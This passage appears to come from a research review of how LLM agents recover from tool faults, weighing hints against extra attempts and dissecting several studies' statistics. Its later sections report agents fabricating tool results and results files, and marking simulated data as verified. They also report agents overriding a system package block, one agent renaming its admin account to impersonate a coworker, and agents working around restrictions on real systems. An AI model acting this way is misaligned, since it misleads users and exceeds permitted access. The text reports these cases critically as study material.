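PALADIN and Fission-GRPO show that targeted practice can improve recovery, but ordinary reasoning training does not deliberately include it. The models' results before this practice give some idea of how well they recover with ordinary training alone. Before PALADIN's training, the reasoning model AM-Thinking V1 recovered from 49.87 per cent of failures, while the three instruct models recovered from 22 to 38 per cent. This fits the idea that reasoning training helps with explicit faults, although the models differ in size and origin. Qwen3-8B, which can also think before acting, succeeded on only about 20 per cent of tasks after an error before Zhang and colleagues trained it.

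*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) provides a more direct test. Models answered a question and then read an argument for a different answer, which could be right or wrong. A wrong argument resembles a silent fault because the model has to weigh a plausible falsehood against what it already knows. The models often gave way to the argument, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was right and the argument wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3 per cent of the time and Gemma-2 9B 25.1 per cent. When the model was wrong and the argument right, the figures were 84.1 and 93.2 per cent.

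Abbasloo and Cheng then trained both models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The models' first answers improved, but they still abandoned right answers about as often as before. Training the same models with SCoRe had the same result. Better answers would count as error avoidance here, and neither kind of training improved the models' ability to judge a challenge.

A method that rewards this judgement was more successful. The model answers, argues against its own answer, decides whether the argument is right and then answers again. Training rewards correct decisions as well as correct answers, and penalises both abandoning a right answer and rejecting a valid objection. The share of right answers abandoned under challenge was 25.3 percentage points lower for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 points lower for Gemma-2 9B than with the ordinary training methods. The improvement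 also held against stronger models not used in training.

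## Whether more attempts or a diagnosis rescues failed runs

Training may improve recovery by making an agent explore more, diagnose errors better, or both. Researchers can test these explanations more directly by keeping the model fixed and changing either how many steps it gets or what it is told. More steps should rescue agents that fail because they stop too soon, while a description of the problem should help more if they fail because they don't know what went wrong.

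### Twelve models with unreliable tools

Tian and colleagues made this comparison with ToolBench-X, whose 1,106 tasks cover areas such as shopping, health and personal finance. Most tasks need four tools. Each task has one correct answer, such as an amount or a date, and contains one of five kinds of fault. The researchers kept only tasks where at least one route led to the correct answer despite the fault.

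The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by two OpenAI models and by Qwen3.5-35B with thinking off and on.

| Fault | What goes wrong | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5, thinking off | Qwen3.5, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation | 41.8 | 51.8 | 42.6 | 45.4 |
| Invocation error | Arguments go missing or change on the way to the tool | 24.9 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 30.1 |
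| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | 29.1 | 35.8 | 29.1 | 36.2 |
| Output drift | The result has an unexpected format, such as an added unit | 52.7 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or inconsistent results | 30.0 | 35.0 | 31.9 | 35.0 |
| All tasks | | 35.9 | 45.3 | 37.2 | 41.9 |

GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by 20 points on output drift but by only three on invocation errors, so its advantage was mainly in reading oddly formatted results. Tian and colleagues did not publish fault-free scores for these models, so we can't tell how much of the overall gap comes from better recovery. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest of the twelve models, at 51.3 per cent.

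Thinking helped Qwen3.5. Without it, the model scored below an older Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which reached 40.3 per cent, also without thinking. Tian and colleagues infer that explicit reasoning helps more than larger size alone. But the two Qwen models without thinking are almost the same size, so comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of scale.

After the first failed call, the models called the same tool again in 44 to 76 per cent of runs and ended the run in fewer than 12 per cent. Neither frequent retrying nor frequent switching between tools went with high accuracy. Accuracy also correlated only weakly with the number of calls, at 0.33, which can't be distinguished from chance with twelve models.

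Tian and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by behaviour. In 73 per cent of GPT-4o's failures, the agent kept calling tools at length without recovering, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 28 per cent for Doubao. The most accurate model was therefore not the most persistent.

### Ten more rounds or a hint

For the main comparison, Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the tasks. When an agent failed a task, it received either ten more rounds of one action each or a hint describing the problem with the tools.

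More rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the hint raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 52.0 per cent with more rounds and 84.0 per cent with the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5 and 77.5 per cent. The published ranges imply that GPT-5.4-Mini had first solved 97 of the 200 tasks, so more rounds rescued seven of its 103 failures and the hint rescued 71.

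Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that these agents needed information more than time. But the experiment put exploration at a disadvantage in several ways.

The prompt for the extra rounds shows that the agent restarted the task with an edited record of its failed attempt in the context. A wrong draft can make a new attempt more likely to repeat the same mistake, as Cheng and colleagues found with maths problems. The benchmark's standard instructions also allowed an agent without hints to retry a failed tool only once. If that limit applied during the extra rounds, as seems likely, the agent could not have used a service that needed three attempts, however many rounds remained.

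Even the small gain from more rounds may be partly luck. The experimenters used the correct answers to repeat only the runs that had failed, so a second attempt could add successes but not lose any. An agent in ordinary use doesn't know which of its runs have failed. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that using correct answers in this way had inflated earlier claims about self-correction.

The hints may also have included part of the remedy, not just a diagnosis. A language model wrote both the faults and the hints, and the instructions for using the hints show that they could specify which inputs a tool needed or that a value needed converting. Tian and colleagues did check that no hint gave away the final answer.

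The agent may also have had no way to learn what the hint contained, a problem that He and colleagues guarded against in SSCBench. Tian and colleagues confirmed that a route to the right answer existed, but the agent may not have been able to read anything that pointed to it.

### Whether the evidence was there to find

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) examined this problem for faults that remove part of a tool's result. A human annotator judged whether the right answer could still be worked out, at least in part, from each of 60 damaged results. It could in all 20 mild cases, 14 of the 20 moderate ones and 7 of the 20 severe ones. Agents therefore can't be blamed for failing in many of the severe cases, and a hint there would supply information missing from the result.

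The mild cases count against the agents. The evidence was present in all the mild results that the annotator checked, but at least one of the seven models succeeded on only 23 of the benchmark's 48 mild tasks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 27.8 per cent of tasks across all three levels. (The annotator's 68.3 per cent is not directly comparable, because it includes partial answers and the models had to be fully correct.)

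*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also suggests that some warning signs appear early. A simple statistical model could predict whether a run would fail from features visible after the first tool call, such as how many words the question shared with the result. But these features may only indicate that a question is hard, so the prediction doesn't show that an agent could have diagnosed the fault.

### Which information helps

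In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), agents played text adventure games, and a program checked their proposed moves. With the program's ordinary error messages, a Qwen model won 14 of 50 games and a Llama model won 8. When the messages also listed valid alternatives, the models won 36 and 29 within the same limit of four calls. On a subset of 15 games, doubling the limit to eight calls without listing alternatives led to no additional wins.

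This agrees with Tian and colleagues that information matters more than budget, but differs on which information matters. Messages that located the error and gave the observed value, but did not list alternatives the agents could use instead, barely improved on the ordinary ones.

Panthi and Abdelfattah found something similar with their monitor for silent faults. The monitor learns simple rules from fault-free runs of other tasks, such as that a price is always positive or that the flight number in a result matches the one in the request. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves it in place and adds a notice that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could try. Across their four main models, this raised the completion rate from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent. The notice still helped when the two DeepSeek models had 8,192-token thinking budgets, so longer thinking did not replace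 it.

The researchers detected no benefit from a precise diagnosis. In a separate test, agents completed 40 of 114 runs when the notice named the broken rule and 43 when it said only that the result might be unreliable. Both notices included a list of tools, which mattered more than the diagnosis. When the researchers attached the vaguer warning to every result, completions rose from 29 to 43 of 114 with the list, but only to 30 without it. These tests could easily miss a difference of less than about 18 points, so a precise diagnosis may still help a little.

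The agents could already call every tool on the list, but no tool description named its substitutes, so they had to infer them from what each tool did. After a notice in the main study, they switched to a listed substitute 48.6 per cent of the time and retried the same tool 14.0 per cent of the time. Most runs still failed, although the monitor catches about four in five corrupted results of this kind. Runs therefore often failed even when the fault was detected and the agent knew the alternatives.

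A notice can help without listing tools when the task doesn't depend on finding a substitute. On the shop tasks in τ-bench, Panthi and Abdelfattah gave some orders an impossible status. Their notice stated the expected and observed values and advised the agent to check, but it named no tools. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 50 tasks with the notice and 6 without it. With a different fault, in which the payment no longer matched the price of the items, it completed 35 of 50 with or without the notice. A notice has less room to help when an agent can already finish the task despite the fault.

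Panthi and Abdelfattah also compared the notice with a method that uses more computing power, in which a second model reviewed each planned call up to five times before it ran. On 160 runs, the reviewer raised completions from 29 to 35, while the notice raised them to 53. The reviewer increased the cost by 498 per cent and the notice by 7 per cent. A reviewer that examines planned calls can't easily catch a corrupted result, so this comparison doesn't show how well review works in general.

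Extra information helps less when the error message already contains what the agent needs. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write database queries. After a failed query, the system either passed on the database's raw error message or had a language model turn it into detailed guidance. The corrected queries matched the expected result 19.9 per cent of the time with the raw message and 20.9 per cent with the guidance. The system detected failures and retried queries in both cases, so the result shows only that the detailed guidance added little to the raw message.

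### The same error in a different place

All of these comparisons assume that an agent uses the information it receives. Woo and colleagues showed that whether it does can depend on where an error message appears. They gave small open models 60 simple scenarios, such as looking up a flight, and made the tool fail. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, but stop and tell the user if the error is unrecoverable.

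The researchers either left the error message in the tool's result or removed the failed call from the history and put the message in a note at the end of the user's request. In half the conditions, they also added a sentence of advice, for example that retrying should work. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent took the right next step.

| Form of the error | Qwen3-8B: retries | Qwen3-8B: stops | Qwen3.6-35B: retries | Qwen3.6-35B: stops | Llama-3.1-8B: retries | Llama-3.1-8B: stops |
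|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool result | 0 | 100 | 33 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| In the tool result, with advice | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 10 |
| In a note | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| In a note, with advice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Qwen3-8B never retried after a temporary error when the error message was left in the tool result. It always retried when the same message appeared in a note with no added diagnosis. Its failure in the first case therefore doesn't show that it lacked information or the ability to retry. But the note also made the model call the tool again after 40 per cent of unrecoverable errors, so it did not simply improve the model's judgement.

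Llama-3.1-8B almost always called the tool again, whatever the error, so a test with only temporary faults would make its recovery look nearly perfect. Adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note had no effect in 60 cases. When the researchers kept the failed call in the history and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B was also sensitive to the form of the message. It stopped correctly in 95 per cent of cases with the original form, 2 per cent when the note replaced the failed call, and 100 per cent when the note came in a new user message.

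Accurate information still mattered. On ToolMaze, Woo and colleagues' rules for recognising errors led to the right advice for only 29.8 per cent of explicit errors. A version given the exact error type passed 17 to 19 percentage points more of the faulted runs, even though it put its advice in the tool result, which was the less effective place in the earlier tests.

Woo and colleagues also ran a coding agent on six small projects that needed data from a service. When the service refused access, Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.7 requests and wrote a made-up results file in two of its six runs. Qwen3-32B averaged 3.8 requests and made up results in three of six. With the added message, both models made one request, reported the problem and invented nothing in every run. The sample is tiny, but a correct explanation of the error helped where more attempts could not have. Advice can also do harm,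 as in AgentFaultBench, where it led agents to give up on faults that would have cleared.

### Diagnosis by the agent itself

Supplying a hint tests whether an agent can use a diagnosis, but in practice the agent usually has to produce its own. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, gave agents tasks that each model had failed three times. After another failure, the agent studied its own run and wrote a lesson without outside feedback. The researchers then checked a sample of the lessons by hand.

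GPT-5.6 Sol identified the wrong cause in 25 to 39 per cent of the lessons, depending on the benchmark, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 32 to 44 per cent under the same method. Agents sometimes credited the behaviour that had caused the failure, such as an exhaustive search that used up all their steps. These results support Tian and colleagues' view that diagnosis is a weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, had only partly overcome it.

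Correct diagnoses had limited value beyond the original task. When Zhao and colleagues kept only verified lessons, agents repaired somewhat more of the tasks they had failed. But in four of five comparisons on new tasks, they did no better than agents without lessons. Agents improved slightly on new tasks when they could investigate their failure for ten more turns or see the official assessment of their run. Examples of successful runs helped more. These showed a whole procedure that worked, while the lessons tended to describe one mistake.

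### Exploration learned in training

Giving an agent extra rounds after a failure is a weak test of what reasoning training might teach, because the agent keeps the habits that led it to fail. Reinforcement learning could instead teach it to consult a second source as soon as a result looks odd, which might fit within its existing step limit. *SEAL* (2026) describes a training method that could help separate the effect of learned behaviour from that of extra rounds. It adds recovery hints during training and leaves the test conditions unchanged, so the hints can help in the test only through what the agent has learned.

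The Qwen3.5 pair on ToolBench-X gives limited evidence on this question because both versions had the same ten rounds. The version without thinking failed 128 tasks by using too few tools and 173 by drawing the wrong answer from its results. With thinking, those failures fell to 52 and 96. Failures in which the agent kept calling tools without recovering barely changed, from 282 to 295, and failures in which it stopped early or gave an invalid answer rose from 112 to 200. Tian and colleagues assigned these categories by simple thresholds, so the boundaries are rough. Thinking seems to have helped the agent gather enough results and combine them correctly, but there is little sign that it made the agent better at recovering from a fault once its first attempts had failed.

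## What recorded runs show about naturally occurring errors

Most of the evidence so far comes from errors that researchers planted, but Wu and colleagues found that small models noticed planted errors much more reliably than their own. The alternative is to record ordinary runs, label the mistakes in them and see which ones the model repaired. Because researchers don't choose where these mistakes occur, recovery is again hard to separate from task difficulty. Whether a run passes also depends partly on recovery, so a collection of only passed or only failed runs gives a biased sample of how models recover.

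### Thinking and instruct models on ordinary questions

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, labelled 15,282 written solutions by 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight were thinking models and seven were not, and most came from model families that include both kinds. Eight of the 15 answered text questions and the other seven answered questions about images, all without tools.

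GPT-4o read each solution alongside the correct answer and marked which of seven kinds of failure it contained. For text questions, these included factual errors, invalid reasoning steps, misread questions and skipped steps. The recovery rate is then

recovery rate = solutions with a failure that reach the right answer / all solutions with a failure

The table gives percentages for thinking models first and the comparison models second. A lucky guess is a correct answer reached by wrong reasoning.

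| Benchmark | Accuracy | Solutions with an invalid step | Recovery rate | Lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81.4 / 74.3 | 28.6 / 29.1 | 40.8 / 17.8 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 51.4 / 51.5 | 51.1 / 41.4 | 16.8 / 6.3 | 6.6 / 2.7 |
| VisualPuzzles | 36.5 / 29.7 | 77.6 / 72.7 | 23.0 / 8.4 | 15.1 / 5.1 |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 77.5 / 66.6 | 31.9 / 55.3 | 45.9 / 47.5 | 11.9 / 27.0 |
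| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 59.2 / 52.4 | 44.6 / 53.1 | 32.9 / 33.8 | 11.5 / 18.3 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 54.1 / 58.4 | 39.7 / 44.4 | 11.1 / 24.5 | 4.4 / 11.8 |

At face value, thinking helps for different reasons on different tasks. On MATH-500, both groups made invalid steps about equally often, but the thinking models scored seven points higher because more of their flawed solutions ended in the right answer, which looks like better recovery. On MathVista and MMMU, recovery rates were nearly equal, and the thinking models did better because they made fewer errors.

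The pattern was different on MMLU-Pro, where the thinking models made more invalid steps than the comparison models, recovered from more of them, and finished with the same accuracy. One possible reason is that long thinking records false starts that a short answer leaves out. When a model writes down a bad idea and then drops it, that counts as both an invalid step and a recovery.

On LogiQA2, the comparison models were more accurate than the thinking models and had a higher recovery rate, although they skipped necessary steps in 34.2 per cent of solutions, compared with 20.3 per cent for the thinking models. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that these shortcuts work because quickly recognizing the form of an argument helps in answering the questions.

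Lucky guesses inflate the recovery rate in all of these comparisons. They are one of the seven kinds of failure but are correct by definition, so each one counts as a recovery. They appear to account for most of the comparison models' recoveries on LogiQA2 and MathVista. Solutions with no labelled failure were right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. If we assume 98 per cent, then of all the comparison models' LogiQA2 solutions, about 13 per cent were recoveries and 11.8 per cent were lucky guesses. On MathVista, the figures were about 30 and 27 per cent.

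Leaving out lucky guesses lowers the recovery rate on LogiQA2 to about 3 per cent for both groups, so the thinking models' disadvantage disappears. On MathVista the rate becomes about 22 per cent for thinking models and 7 per cent for the others, and on MMMU about 17 and 11 per cent. The thinking models also stay ahead on MATH-500, at about 19 per cent against 6, although lucky guesses account for more than four points of their seven-point lead in accuracy.

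These estimates suggest that thinking models recover more often on five of the six benchmarks, a broader advantage than the published rates show. They also suggest that recovery is rare, since even on MathVista nearly four in five of the remaining flawed solutions ended in a wrong answer. The estimates are rough because they depend on GPT-4o's ability to tell a lucky guess from an untidy but genuine repair, and because the false starts that may inflate the thinking models' rate on MMLU-Pro could also inflate it on other benchmarks.

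Recovery rates are also hard to compare because models make errors on different questions, which is easiest to see across models of different sizes. Nyandwi and colleagues ran Qwen3 thinking models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500. The recovery rate rose from 28.4 per cent for the smallest model to 71.8 per cent at 4 billion parameters, then fell to 48.6 per cent at 32 billion. The largest model may make fewer errors on easy problems, so its lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it is worse at repairing errors than the 4-billion model.

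### Hesitation and self-correction in the text

Thinking models write phrases such as "wait" and "I'm not sure" much more often than other models. On MATH-500, they expressed doubt in 43.5 per cent of solutions, compared with 8.1 per cent for the other models, and corrected an earlier statement in 54.6 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent. These figures are not necessarily direct evidence that the models check their own work.

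Nyandwi and colleagues tested that reading with a measure they call lift:

lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

Across the text benchmarks, solutions that contained self-correction were right more often, with a lift of 12.4 percentage points. The lift was 1.0 points for considering alternatives and −13.9 for expressing doubt, which means that solutions containing doubt were right less often.

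Models probably hesitate more on hard questions, so a link between doubt and wrong answers doesn't mean that doubt causes them. To control for difficulty, the researchers had the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B each write eight solutions to each of 250 MATH-500 problems, and compared solutions to the same problem. For the thinking version, doubt made no difference, but solutions with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without. For the instruct version, solutions with a self-correction were right 8 points more often.

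Self-correction is therefore related to success, at least in this model. It is still weak evidence of checking, partly because it appeared in 46.2 per cent of lucky guesses across the text benchmarks and only 24.0 per cent of solutions with sound reasoning. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer when it assigned the labels, which may have made it more likely to label a correction as successful when the solution reached that answer.

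The same problem affects the most striking result. The text answer was right 99.6 per cent of the time when GPT-4o judged that a model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning, and 20.0 per cent of the time when it judged otherwise. A judge that knows the answer could easily call a confident solution well calibrated because it is right. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that only 3.4 per cent of lucky guesses received this label, so it can't simply restate correctness, but the size of the gap is still hard to trust.

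A small prompting experiment gives better evidence about the effect of doubt. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step, the share of MATH-500 solutions containing doubt rose from 55.0 to 97.6 per cent, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 80.2 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro maths questions fell from 58.4 to 46.3 per cent. The prompt also asked for caveats and admissions of confusion, so doubt may not be the only cause. But the result is consistent with von Recum and colleagues' finding that inserting "Wait" after a wrong step barely helped.

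Visible doubt is an even less reliable sign in agents. In Kraishan's matched pairs, the reasoning models commented on problems less often than the instruct models when tool faults were injected, but changed plan more often. An agent may also express doubt without acting on it.

### Failed runs of multi-agent systems

Runs by tool-using agents show whether an agent that suspected an error acted on the suspicion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents divide up a task and exchange messages. The runs came from two public collections and mostly involved answering questions. Claude read each run in full and identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. It then recorded whether anything in the run contradicted the error, whether any agent noticed, and what the agents did about it.

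The errors usually began early. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median starting point was 18 per cent of the way through the run. About 42 per cent of all errors were bad decisions made with adequate information, and 26 per cent were fabrications, such as a lookup result for a search that no agent had performed.

In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

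An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, or 31 per cent. There was a response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, including some runs where no problem had been clearly flagged. Only four responses removed any part of the false belief, faulty plan or other error that the agents were working from, and none removed all of it.

None of the recorded errors was fully repaired, because Claude recorded the error that led to each failure, and a fully repaired error could not have led to one. The agents did repair other errors. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. In most of those 11, the agents had made a real error at the marked step, repaired it, and then failed because of a different one.

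The detection rate of 31 per cent probably also underestimates how often agents in general notice their errors. Suppose 100 runs each contain one serious error, which the agents notice in 60 runs and repair in 45, and only the repaired runs succeed. Of the 55 failed runs, just 15 would be ones in which the agents noticed the error. A study of only those failures would find a detection rate of 27 per cent rather than 60, and a repair rate of zero rather than 45 per cent.

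Many of these failures did not come from a lack of information, because the agents had contradicting evidence that they did not use. In 32 of the 68 runs, that evidence was already available when the error occurred. In the others it came later, possibly after the agents had done work that was hard to undo. This matches He and colleagues' timing results in SSCBench, where agents sometimes endorsed a false report after reading the evidence against it.

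Wang and colleagues also asked whether returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix it. Claude judged that it would in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. This is reason to doubt that extra attempts alone would fix most such runs, though nobody reran the agents to check.

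There are two other reasons for caution. First, Claude had been told that every run had failed, which makes early warning signs easier to spot, and the researchers report checking by hand only the 11 runs in which Claude placed the error's origin later than the human label. Claude did, though, place the origin within one step of the human label in 59 per cent of the runs that had one. Second, software ended some runs early. In 16 of the 29 annotated runs of one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the surrounding program then supplied a final answer that no agent had written, so the agents had no further chance to recover.

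### Coding errors in passed and failed runs

Including successful runs makes it possible to observe repairs, but comparing them with failed runs distorts the results in a different way. *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), a blog post by Snorkel AI, analyses about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models on 99 coding tasks. Snorkel AI offers datasets and test environments to AI developers. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A language model found and labelled the errors, and the post doesn't describe any check of the labels.

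Passed tasks had an average of 2.09 errors, and failed tasks had 2.71. The agents recovered from 95.0 per cent of the errors in passed tasks and 73.5 per cent of those in failed tasks. Snorkel AI concludes that recovery, rather than error avoidance, is the main difference between success and failure.

Part of this difference is circular. A run with a serious error that the agent never repairs will usually fail, so passed runs contain few unrepaired serious errors, however good the agent is at recovery. Suppose every run has two serious errors, the agent repairs each with a probability of 0.8, and a run passes only if the agent repairs both. The recovery rate is then 100 per cent in passed runs and 44 per cent in failed ones, even though the agent's ability is the same in both. The gap of 21.5 points between passed and failed runs therefore can't show that better recovery ability caused the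 successes.

Failed runs averaged 2.71 errors, and the agents recovered from 73.5 per cent of them, leaving an average of only 0.72 unrepaired errors per run. At least 28 per cent of failed runs must therefore have had no unrepaired error among those labelled. Something else caused these failures, perhaps code that ran normally but did the wrong thing. Apart from missing output, all the error types named in the post come with an error message or a crash, so this kind of analysis probably misses many silent errors.

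Comparing whole models avoids sorting runs by outcome. The last column is the number of errors times the share the model did not repair.

| Model | Errors per task | Recovery rate | Unrepaired errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.09 | 87.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 3.04 | 83.5% | 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.97 | 70.2% | 0.89 |

If Qwen 3 Coder had made as few errors as Claude Opus 4.5 but still repaired them at its own rate, it would have left about 0.34 errors per task unrepaired. So around two-thirds of the gap between these two models comes from making fewer errors. In the comparison with Nemotron 3 Nano, recovery accounts for over half of the gap. These results are less one-sided than the post's headline suggests. The models also made different errors, and the comparison includes no GPT-4-era model or matched reasoning and instruct versions, so it can't show what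 has changed since 2024 or why.

Snorkel AI writes that "persistence pays off" for Qwen 3 Coder, but its post doesn't report how many attempts a recovery took. We can't tell whether the model kept trying until something worked or understood each error and fixed it.

The results by type of error agree better with the injection experiments. Agents recovered from 96 per cent of errors in which they lacked permission to run a file, and from 95 per cent of those caused by an unrecognised command or option. Both kinds of error produce clear messages and have standard fixes. Agents recovered from only 16 per cent of the 38 errors in which they couldn't find a server's network address, and from 39 per cent of the 31 in which a server refused the connection or couldn't be reached. Some of those network problems may have been impossible to fix, and the post doesn't separately count cases in which the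 agent was right to stop.

### Workarounds that count as recovery

Some of the standard fixes are also questionable outside a test environment. Many Linux systems block the usual way of installing Python packages when it could interfere with software managed by the operating system. Snorkel AI reports a 93 per cent recovery rate for this error and lists the option "--break-system-packages", which overrides the block, as a typical fix. This is harmless in a disposable test environment but could damage other programs on a computer that someone relies on, where a careful agent would look for a safer method or ask first.

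A persistent agent can also take a bad action and still fail the task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different coworker and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, without ever changing the name back.

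A benchmark that scores only completed tasks rewards an agent for getting past an obstacle even when the obstacle is a restriction it should respect. ToolMaze, by contrast, also scores correct stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions on real websites and servers. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.
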